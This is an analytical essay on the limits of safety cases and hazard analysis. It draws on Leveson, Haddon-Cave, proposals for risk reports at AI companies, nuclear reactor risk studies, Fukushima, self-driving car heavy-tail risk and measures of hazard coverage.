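Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the solution. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument that a system is safe. Her first objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to overlook or explain away evidence against it.

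In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge every kind of argument a company might submit. A European regulator had told her that the systems in his industry were too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted probabilistic arguments instead. When she asked how they could tell whether the probabilities were reasonable, he had no answer.

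Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about "self-fulfilling prophecies". He found that people writing military safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why its hazards might make it unsafe. In 2017, he extended the warning to Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal of a diagram already states the answer the author wants, so the author must take care that the logic leads to the answer and not the other way round.

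Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, applies the criticism to AI companies. He expects that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the effects would be worse in a company that would probably carry on even if nobody could write a good safety case, since its staff would also be under pressure to make the case look good.

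Safety engineers disagree about how serious confirmation bias in safety cases is. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. But a contributor to the email discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew. He pointed out that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, who do not require a safety case, and to regulators who do. This is one engineer's impression, but it suggests that the bias may come from the company's wish for approval as much as from the document's format.

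### How selective reporting changes the odds

A numerical example makes the sceptics' argument precise. Suppose developers have assessed 1,000 hazards, and 10% of them are unacceptable. The developers report 80% of the acceptable results and 10% of the unacceptable ones, and leave the other hazards in the log without evidence.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
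| All hazards | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Reported | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Unreported | 180 | 90 | 33% |

An unreported hazard therefore has a one in three chance (90/270) of being unacceptable. Even if all the reported results are accurate, they make the system look much safer than it is.

In general, let p be the share of hazards that are unacceptable, a the chance that developers report an acceptable result, and b the chance that they report an unacceptable one. The probability that an unreported hazard is unacceptable is then

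p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The calculation assumes that the developers have an accurate result for every hazard, that the reporting rates are the same for all hazards of each kind, and that the reviewer has the full list and can see what is missing. The three percentages are invented. The effect depends on the gap between a and b. In the example, developers omit 90% of unacceptable results and 20% of acceptable ones, a ratio of 4.5.

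If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to p and the effect disappears. This happens if the developers choose which hazards to assess before they know any results. Suppose they draw lots for 730 of the 1,000 hazards, assess them and report whatever they find. On average, they report 657 acceptable results and 73 unacceptable ones. The remaining 270 hazards then include an average of 27 unacceptable ones, which is again 10%.

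Choosing early is not enough if the developers can guess the results. An engineer who expects H7 to fail can leave it off the test plan, and the missing result is a bad sign even though nobody ran the test. The choice has to be independent of the likely outcome, or somebody else has to make it. Leveson prefers regulation that prescribes a process partly for this reason. In a later message, Leveson argued that a company that must follow a set process does not select what to show the regulator. However, a fixed process can miss the hazards of a new kind of system, and its users can still interpret a result too favourably.

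A published plan would keep more of a safety case's flexibility. The author would list the hazards, tests and pass marks in advance, then report every result. If the result for H7 were missing, the reviewer would know that the author had promised it and could ask why.

In the ten-hazard example, the reviewer has to consider why six hazards have no evidence. Developers with the reporting rates above would leave out 27% of hazards on average, or two or three out of ten, so six gaps suggest another cause as well, such as a lack of time. If the developers reported only 43% of their acceptable results, and still 10% of the unacceptable ones, they would leave out about six hazards in ten, and each unreported hazard would have about a 15% chance of being unacceptable. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of H5 to H10 is unacceptable would then be about 62%, compared with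 47% if the gaps were unrelated to the results.

So an innocent reason for most of the gaps weakens the sceptics' inference without defeating it. The reviewer should ask which of H5 to H10 anyone has tested and request those results first. Even then, one contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) cautioned that a system can be acceptably safe even though the argument for it is "full of holes".

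### An independent search for hazards

One remedy is to give the hazard analysis to people who have no stake in the answer. Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, describe a "non-advocate" assessment of a new US missile defence system. The analysts found so many ways the system could launch a missile inadvertently that testing and deployment stopped for six months.

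In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. The danger came from cases that the software did not cover, or from obscure timing problems between components. The analysts used Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts first model what controls what in the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then work out which constraints the system must obey to stay safe, and look for situations in which it would break them, such as a controller acting on late or missing feedback.

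The six-month delay is good evidence that the search found something its sponsors took seriously. But the analysts were independent and used a new method, so the example does not show how much the independence and the method each contributed. Leveson says that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found some of the scenarios. If so, independence alone would not have been enough to find them.

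In the ten-hazard example, an independent team would first ask how the machine could kill somebody, and then look at the evidence for H1 to H4. The team might discover the link between H7 and the alarm for H2, or add an eleventh hazard to the log. A reviewer who only checks the author's argument is less likely to do either.

Searching for harm independently takes skilled people. Leveson reported that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs and that Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She argued from these figures that American regulators could not run a safety case regime properly. They would also struggle to run an independent search on each installation, unless the operators paid outside analysts to do it.

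### Risk cases

The name "risk case" covers two different proposals. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the safety case and rename it to show that the document is about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The regulator or the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep the concept of a safety case, and in 2017 he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Leveson overstates his criticism when she writes in her slides that the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases.

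The other proposal is that reviewers examine a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, as Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI. Whoever writes the risk case has to argue that the system is dangerous, so they have a reason to look for results the developer would prefer to leave out.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that the author of a risk case finds half of the 90 unacceptable hazards that the developers left out. The other 45 are now among 225 hazards with no reported result, so the chance that any one of these is unacceptable falls from 33% to 20%. The reviewer also has 45 specific problems to deal with. But this works only if the risk case's author has access to the system and the skill to examine it. Without them, a short risk case could reassure the reviewer without good reason. Someone who sets out to show danger can also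 be biased, so the reviewer still has to weigh the evidence in both documents.

Greenblatt would put both sides in one document, which he calls a risk report. It would compile all the significant evidence about a company's current and near-future catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks the evidence cannot rule out. It would not need to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check the work, ask for missing information, and say publicly whether the company had redacted anything important.

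Greenblatt considers the objection that developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that a company that merely reports evidence can say nobody has found a compelling sign of danger. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects a demand for safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that "this safety case was poorly done" would move anyone to take strong action. He would still have developers say when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety, and possibly include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

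Much of this dispute is about who can stop the system. British nuclear regulators can refuse permission to build a reactor if the safety argument is missing. If nobody can stop a company, a report that draws attention to the worst evidence may be more useful than a failed attempt to prove safety. Where a regulator has that power, replacing the safety case with a risk report could weaken the regulator, because the developer would no longer have to justify going ahead.

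A risk report can also leave out risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since published a 104-page report, and the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes that future editions add a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission.

### Challenging each step of the argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, keeps the safety case but changes how its author builds it. The author states one level of the argument, looks for reasons it might be wrong, and deals with the serious ones before going on to the next level. Independent reviewers repeat the search later, preferably at several points in the project.

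Hawkins lists five ways to deal with a challenge. The author can refute it, change the system or the argument, give better grounds for trusting the evidence, show that the operators will take the necessary precautions, or monitor the system in use for signs that the challenge is right.

His example is another insulin pump. The hazard log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before supporting the claims about these hazards with evidence, the argument's author asks what could undermine the list. Reports from earlier pumps show that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials, so the author adds this hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. To address the risk that the log is still incomplete, the author adds an argument about how the team searched for hazards and a system for users to report new ones.

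The method produces adverse evidence while the designers can still act on it. It also leaves a record of the challenges, so a reviewer can see what the author considered and rejected. Its weakness is that the author is the first challenger and may miss the most damaging objection or dismiss it too easily. Hawkins has illustrated the method only on this simple example, and leaves tests on more complex systems and by independent developers to later work.

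### The reply that good safety cases already do this

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend established safety engineering practice against some of these criticisms. They object to Clymer's proposal on the grounds that industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. They cite two earlier works for this but do not describe the ministry's review or its reasons.

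The ministry's recent guidance still uses the term "safety case", so it did not adopt Haddon-Cave's new name. We can learn little from that about the value of a second, opposing document. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that risk cases were originally supposed to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer wants reviewers to have both. The ministry also kept much of what Haddon-Cave wanted, though under the old name. In its safety standard, it covers counter-evidence and asks people to keep trying to refute a safety case.

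They reply to Greenblatt that a safety case should include evidence about risk gathered throughout a system's development. They think his criticism echoes an old debate within safety engineering about "paper safety" and applies to the way AI researchers have used safety cases so far.

This is right about what good guidance asks for, but practice often differs. Hawkins, who also wants to keep safety cases, writes that the search for challenges generally starts only after the safety case is finished, and is done mainly by people other than its author. He thinks this encourages confirmation bias. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had guidance that clearly set out the purpose of a safety case, but they still looked for documents that would show the aircraft was safe. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an author has looked for adverse evidence, and should ask to see what the author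 found.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime after the Piper Alpha disaster and later designed Australia's offshore regulator, relies on the reviewer instead. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is important and says this is why both countries insist that the regulator challenge safety cases rigorously. He also points out that prescriptive rules rest on a similar assumption, that a company that follows them will be safe. His answer depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff, which Leveson doubts the United States would pay for.

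### The missing evidence that safety cases work

Neither side has good data on which approach prevents more accidents. According to Wilkinson, Leveson claimed in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support the claim. Leveson also argues that the industries with the best records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive rules. But oil rigs and airliners differ in many ways besides regulation, and in the same discussion she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to the way they regulate safety.

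Wilkinson would have liked her to quote more from a 2003 review of the British regime by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. But the review covers perceived benefits, and people who have spent years on a safety case may overrate what it achieved.

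In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three York researchers who develop safety case methods, found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety overall and called the evidence base "poor". The main study they identified relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Accounts of successful projects were detailed anecdotes. They rejected some criticisms of safety cases but considered the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

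Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, so its absence does not show that prescriptive rules or risk reports would work better. Such evidence is hard to gather because major accidents are rare, companies seldom share their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same project twice to compare methods. They recommend observing how engineers use safety cases in practice, then testing rival explanations of what the work achieves, including unflattering ones. They argue that a safety case always has some effect, if only because it costs money that could have gone to other safety work.

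Andrew Rae, then also at York, suggested in the 2014 discussion that researchers test two smaller questions, which are easier to answer. One is whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders a reviewer in finding weaknesses, and the other is whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe changes what they find. He proposed that people on opposite sides of the dispute design the experiments together. The researchers could, for example, plant the same faults in a system for two groups of reviewers, give only one group the safety case, and count how many faults each group finds.

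## How much risk lies outside the hazards that were analysed

A partial argument may be nearly right if the hazards it has evidence for carry most of the risk, but it is misleading if they do not. Engineers who want to concentrate the evidence on certain hazards assume they can tell which ones carry most of the risk. Nuclear power offers a way to check this assumption, because American engineers have analysed some reactors more than once and included more hazards the second time.

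Reactor risk assessments divide the causes of accidents into internal events, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and external events, such as earthquakes, floods and storms. By convention, most fires count as external even if they start inside the plant.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Browns Ferry fire

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Its staff spent three years and millions of dollars on it. They analysed two reactors in detail, at Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to 98 others. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation and concluded that fires and earthquakes added very little to the risk.

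An accident had already cast doubt on that conclusion. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent of one another. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves. The reactor's only source of water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the long term. The operators repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

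In 1977, the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, observed that nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little to risk as the study claimed.

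WASH-1400's argument for ignoring earthquakes contained mistakes. The report argued that a core would melt only if an earthquake knocked out at least two safety systems. But it did not account for the number of possible pairs (ten systems make 45 pairs), and it used an incorrect formula for the chance that both systems in a pair fail. An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, so it can easily break two unrelated systems. Hsieh and Okrent started from different assumptions and found that earthquakes might add significantly to the risk.

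In an appendix, the study's staff put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would melt the core at 1 in 300. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because the tank that supplied them all with compressed air ran out, but part of this calculation treated their failure as random. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

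### The dispute over completeness and error bounds

Lewis and colleagues accepted that no list of accident sequences can be complete. They thought an analyst should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that only small contributions to risk are missing. They called a missing sequence significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

By that standard, nobody had found a significant omission in the three years since publication. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might add a little to the estimate or multiply it by a small factor, but would not raise it tenfold. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to be highly confident that its risk was far below the levels that experience had already ruled out.

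The committee agreed that WASH-1400 greatly understated its uncertainty. The study's staff had said their result could be wrong by a factor of five, which the committee considered too small, though it could not offer a better figure. The committee found errors in both directions, so it also could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The staff had handled common-cause failures poorly, which made the risk look smaller. They had also given little credit to operators who improvise, as the crew at Browns Ferry did, which made it look larger. On the MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

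The research company Science Applications, Inc. disputed part of this in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It argued that WASH-1400's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. Both sides therefore agreed that WASH-1400 understated its uncertainty, though they disagreed about whether reactors were safer or more dangerous than it suggested.

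### Surry and Peach Bottom again

About 15 years later, the NRC analysed both reactors again in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants, this time with detailed models of fires and earthquakes. The table gives the average estimates of core damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation. It has two figures for earthquakes because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, disagreed about how often strong earthquakes occur.

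| | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Fire | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Earthquake (EPRI) | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Earthquake (Livermore) | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Total with EPRI's figure | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Total with Livermore's figure | 16.7 | 10.2 |

Internal events therefore account for 24% to 53% of the total at Surry and 4% to 16% at Peach Bottom. An analyst who left out fires and earthquakes would have missed from about half to nearly all of the risk.

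The risk was still concentrated in a few places. NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the plants, reports that analysts also considered lightning, aircraft crashes, tornadoes and volcanoes, and used bounding analyses to show that most such hazards were insignificant. Two hazards on the longer list mattered a great deal, and WASH-1400 had dismissed both. A few hazards may well account for most of the risk, but that helps a partial argument only if its evidence covers those hazards.

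Fires and earthquakes matter so much because they can disable several protections at once. At Surry, a fire in one switchgear room could damage the cables for two sets of pumps and lead to core damage without any other failure. Peach Bottom has four emergency diesel generators, but all four are cooled by the same water system, which an earthquake could disable.

These averages are very uncertain, especially for earthquakes. At Surry, Livermore's average is 11.6 but its median is about 1.5, because a small chance of a very high risk pulls the average up. By median, internal events are the largest single source of risk at Surry. At Peach Bottom, fire risk exceeds the risk from internal events by both average and median.

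The first four hazards in the ten-hazard example add up to 4 in 100,000 a year, which happens to match Surry's figure for internal events. If H5 to H10 added as much as fires and earthquakes did at Surry, the total would be 7.6 in 100,000 with EPRI's figure, which is within the limit of 10, or 16.7 with Livermore's, which is well over it. If they added the same proportion as at Peach Bottom, the total would be about 25 or 90. The reviewer cannot tell from H1 to H4 which of these ratios applies to the machine.

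Peach Bottom's ratio is high partly because the plant is so well protected against internal events. As engineers reduce the risk from the hazards they have analysed, a larger share of what remains comes from the others. NRC staff warn readers to be cautious about any estimate below 1 in 100,000 a year, since hazards outside the analysis may then dominate. A very low figure for the analysed hazards therefore gives the reviewer more reason to ask about the rest.

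The second study also revised the assessment of internal events. In 1975, leaks of cooling water dominated the risk at Surry. By 1990, the main danger was a loss of all alternating-current power, from the grid and the plant's own generators. Analysts had also learned that the seals on the main coolant pumps can fail, which helped raise their estimate of small-leak frequency tenfold. The total for internal events still fell, because Surry's owner had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other. A safety claim can therefore survive the discovery of a new hazard if the plant has gained enough protection in the meantime.

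### The examination of every American plant

Two plants are a small sample. In 1991, the NRC asked the owners of all American nuclear plants to look for vulnerabilities to external events. *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002) summarises the 70 submissions the NRC received.

About a quarter of the plants reported a higher risk from fire than from internal events. In a compilation by EPRI, the share is about a third. For roughly three quarters of the plants, the two figures were within a factor of ten of each other. At four plants the risk from fire was more than ten times the risk from internal events, and at 20 it was less than a tenth. An analysis of internal events therefore gave a reasonable idea of the scale of the risk from fire for the industry as a whole, but was a poor guide to the risk at any one plant.

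The earthquake results depended heavily on the method. According to the NRC's tables for individual plants, the owner of Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania reported 3.2 core damage accidents per 100,000 years with one set of earthquake frequencies and 8.4 with another. South Texas's owner reported 0.019 and 2.2, which differ more than a hundredfold. Surry's owner reported 0.82, about a third of the lower estimate in NUREG-1150.

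Some plants also had a large risk from something that hardly mattered elsewhere. NRC staff give several examples:

- At Salem in New Jersey, better seals where pipes and cables pass through the walls near a door reduced the estimated risk from external events from about 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 10 million. The old figure would have used up the entire limit in the ten-hazard example.
- South Texas put the risk from a chemical release at a nearby factory at 0.8 in 100,000 a year, about 40 times its lower estimate for earthquakes.
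- At Haddam Neck in Connecticut, bounding analyses gave 0.8 in 100,000 for lightning and 0.7 for snow and ice.

The owners found many of these problems by walking through their plants. At one plant, they found some fire sprinklers installed upside down.

The submissions are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. NRC staff checked whether the methods were reasonable but did not verify the results, and many owners had little confidence in their own figures for fire. Some used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which makes the risk from the omitted hazards look larger than it was. The owner of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois first reported a serious weakness to fire, then withdrew the finding after a more detailed analysis assumed that the plant's equipment and operators would cope better. But the examinations covered only reactors at full power and left out sabotage,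 so even the totals that included the omitted hazards were incomplete.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The most costly omission of a hazard was at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup power supplies. Three reactors melted down. The probabilistic analysis by TEPCO, the plant's operator, covered internal events but not tsunamis.

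TEPCO knew about the hazard. The plant's original designers assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and TEPCO had raised the figure to about 6 metres by 2009. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres onto the site. TEPCO treated this as a trial calculation and asked outside experts to study the method. It had not built stronger defences by the time of the accident, when the wave reached about 14 to 15 metres.

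The tsunami therefore resembles H73 on the Nimrod, because both hazards were identified but not followed up. A bounding analysis using the 15.7-metre wave would have shown that the sea could flood the generators and switchgear. TEPCO could then have argued that such a wave was extremely rare, but it would have needed evidence, and the long-term record of large tsunamis on that coast is sparse.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

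Analysts can also look for missing risk by comparing predicted accident rates with actual ones. If they have left out important hazards, accidents should be more common than predicted.

In 1978, there was too little experience for a useful test. American reactors had run for several hundred years in total without a meltdown, roughly as one would expect whether the true rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000. Six months after the Lewis committee reported, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. A stuck valve let out cooling water, and operators made the small leak worse because they misunderstood what was happening. WASH-1400 had named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough attention. This first American test of the study therefore undermined its reassuring tone, although it largely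 supported its list of hazards.

By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 years in total. At WASH-1400's predicted rate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, we would expect 0.7 meltdowns over that time. There were three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the predicted rate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 3%.

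The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Rate per year of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Reactors that melted in them | 5 | 1 in 2,800 |

Counting reactors is right for estimating how often a core melts, but the three at Fukushima melted because of the same tsunami, so they are not three independent tests of a prediction. A defender of WASH-1400 can also object to including Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from the American reactors in the study, while a critic can add earlier accidents in small or experimental reactors, such as the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

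Even if everyone agreed on the count, three accidents would leave a wide range of possible rates. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 23,000, which just includes WASH-1400's estimate. The average also mixes old plants with new ones, and operators made changes after each accident. The record is good evidence against the claim that meltdowns have been extremely rare, but it can't confirm a modern estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a particular plant.

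### The heavy tail in self-driving cars

At Surry and Peach Bottom, most of the missing risk came from two hazards that engineers could name and then analyse. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a car on public roads may instead face what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which many kinds of rare event together make up much of the risk, although each is too unusual to matter by itself.

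Suppose a car has ten common hazards that each cause a dangerous situation once in a million miles, and 100,000 rare hazards that each cause one once in 10 billion miles. Each group produces ten dangerous situations per million miles. The developer tests the car and permanently fixes every hazard the first time it appears. If a hazard occurs at rate λ per mile, the chance that it has not yet appeared after T miles is e^(−λT), so the expected rate of dangerous situations after T miles is the sum of λe^(−λT) over all hazards.

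| Test miles | Common hazards, per million miles | Rare hazards, per million miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 million | less than 0.001 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| 10 billion | 0 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

The first 10 million miles of testing halve the risk, but the next 990 million reduce it by less than a tenth, although the developer keeps finding and fixing new problems. A safety case written after 10 million miles could truthfully report that the developer has fixed every hazard found in testing, even though half of the original risk would remain.

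The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each fix works for only one hazard. That assumption is often too pessimistic. If the car slows down whenever it fails to recognise something, that one control can protect against thousands of rare hazards, including many that nobody has thought of. But it works only if the car detects the failure. The calculation also ignores the new faults that a fix can introduce.

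Crash statistics can test the argument without a list of hazards, because they include crashes from every cause. But it takes a long time to collect enough miles to judge the death rate. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of self-driving cars would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. A major change to the software or a move to a snowier city would make the earlier miles less relevant.

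### Mature and new technologies

A hazard-by-hazard approach suits reactors better than cars on public roads. A reactor stays in one place, its operators control who and what comes near it, and the same weaknesses turn up at one plant after another. According to the NRC, ceramic insulators in the plant's electrical switchyard were a main contributor to risk in almost every earthquake analysis up to NUREG-1150. An engineer who has studied ten plants therefore has a good idea of what to look for at the eleventh. The industry also shares reports of minor failures, so it can learn about many hazards before they cause an accident.

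A new technology has few of these advantages. Its developers have less experience of which hazards matter, and they may change the design or the setting before they have learned much from the last one. So if H1 to H4 are the hazards that came to mind first, a reviewer has less reason to expect them to be the largest. A single neglected hazard may account for most of the remaining risk, as at Fukushima, and finding and fixing it would then help a great deal. If the risk is instead spread over thousands of rare hazards, addressing H5 to H10 would leave most of it in place, and the author would do better to work on controls that are effective whatever goes wrong.

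Age alone does not make a technology mature in this sense. Experience helps only if somebody uses it to look for hazards outside the existing analysis. American reactors had been producing commercial power for well over a decade when WASH-1400 dismissed fires and earthquakes.

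## Whether coverage of hazards can be measured

Reviewers can rarely measure how much of the danger a partial argument covers, because a hazard log rarely provides a reliable total. Engineers can divide the same danger into a few hazards or many, and some hazards are not in the log at all. A reliable measure would make partial arguments easier to judge, because reviewers would know whether an author had evidence for 95% of the hazards or only 40%, and so how large a gap the author had to explain.

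### The share of hazards closed

In the ten-hazard example, the author has evidence for four hazards out of ten, so coverage is 40%. Suppose H1 is "a hand gets caught in the machine". The author could replace it with five entries, one for each opening where this could happen, and divide the existing evidence among them. Coverage rises to 57%, although nobody has run a new test and the machine is exactly as dangerous as before. Other changes to the log have similar effects:

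| Hazard log | Entries with evidence | All entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| H1 split into five | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| H5 to H10 merged into one | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| H7 split into five | 4 | 14 | 29% |

This denominator problem can arise even when analysts are honest. Gleirscher and Carlan explain that what analysts count as a hazard depends on their method. It can be one way a component fails, a combination of failures, or an unsafe command. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing for the same British military project. One log had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other had a single entry, "human error".

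Repeated entries can also inflate a log. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor found the same causes listed several times in safety reviews of oil and gas plants, and warned that clients may mistake a thick pile of worksheets for a thorough review.

The count is still useful for tracking one project over time. If the list of hazards stays the same and the author explains every split and merger, a rise from four closed hazards to seven shows that the team has finished more of the work. The count does not measure how much risk is left, and it should not be used to compare two systems.

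### Weighting hazards by risk or severity

Weighting each hazard by its risk solves the splitting problem, because the five parts of H1 together carry the same risk as H1 did. But the author then needs risk estimates for H5 to H10, the hazards that have no evidence.

If H5 to H10 each have a risk of 1 in a million a year, the evidence covers 87% of the total risk (4 out of 4.6 in 100,000 a year). If the risk from H7 is 1 in 1,000 instead, the evidence covers about 4%. An author who has upper limits on the risks from the six open hazards can use a risk budget instead of a percentage.

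Risk-weighted coverage can also fall when a system gets safer. Suppose each open hazard has a 1 in a million chance of occurring, and engineers make H1 to H4 ten times less likely. The total risk drops from 4.6 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but coverage drops from 87% to 40% because the hazards with evidence now make up less of the total.

Severity is easier to estimate than risk because it leaves out how often an accident happens. In the ten-hazard example, however, every hazard could cause one fatal accident, so weighting by severity still gives 40%. Splitting H1 would again raise the figure to 57%, because catching a hand in any of the five openings could be fatal.

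Analysts also disagree about severity. Caseley and colleagues found 35 hazards that appeared in both contractors' final logs. The contractors gave 23 of them the same severity. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of the disagreement reflected real differences between the designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials.

### Grading the evidence for each hazard

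In a simple count, a hazard is covered whether the evidence is one rough calculation or years of tests. A reviewer could instead grade the evidence for each hazard, for example from 0 for none to 3 for tests that an independent team has repeated.

The grades are most useful as a list, because the reviewer can see the hazards for which the argument is weakest. An average could hide a zero for H7, as could a count of doubts removed. Averaging also makes sense only if the step from 1 to 2 adds as much confidence as the step from 2 to 3, and there is no reason to think it does.

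### The share of operating scenarios tested

Developers of self-driving cars often measure coverage of scenarios instead of hazards. They divide driving into scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and report how many appear in their data or tests.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried several such measures on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They looked for ten categories of scenario and found over 200,000 examples. At about 75% of the moments in the data, at least one of the ten was taking place. In the remaining 25%, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list, or there was no other vehicle nearby. They note that adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise coverage to 100%. (The "ego vehicle" is the car under study.)

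Adding the new category might be sensible, but it would bring the measure to 100% without any new driving data. The measure had already been useful, because it showed that the list did not describe a quarter of the data.

Another of their measures uses 18 labels for things such as the type, position and speed of nearby vehicles. Every label appeared at least ten times in every category, which gives 100% coverage if ten examples are enough. But none of the labels concerned weather or light, so the result would be the same even if every recording came from a dry, sunny day. De Gelder and colleagues suggest separate sets of labels for such conditions, and they distinguish coverage of a list from its completeness.

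*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) requires a coverage measure to give a percentage and to make 100% achievable in practice. This rules out the distance driven, which has no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many exist. Somebody therefore has to choose the total that coverage is measured against. The paper uses the number of scenario classes that the analyst's own model can describe.

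A scenario can also appear in the data or in a test without the car handling it safely, so a reviewer needs the test results as well as the coverage figure.

### How much a single search for hazards misses

Each of these measures starts from a list of identified hazards, so the reviewer needs to know how complete a typical list is. Researchers have studied this by applying different methods for identifying hazards to the same system.

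In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared two methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which asks how each component could fail and what would follow. Another used STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe control. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common. Together they found 30, so each method alone missed more than a quarter of them.

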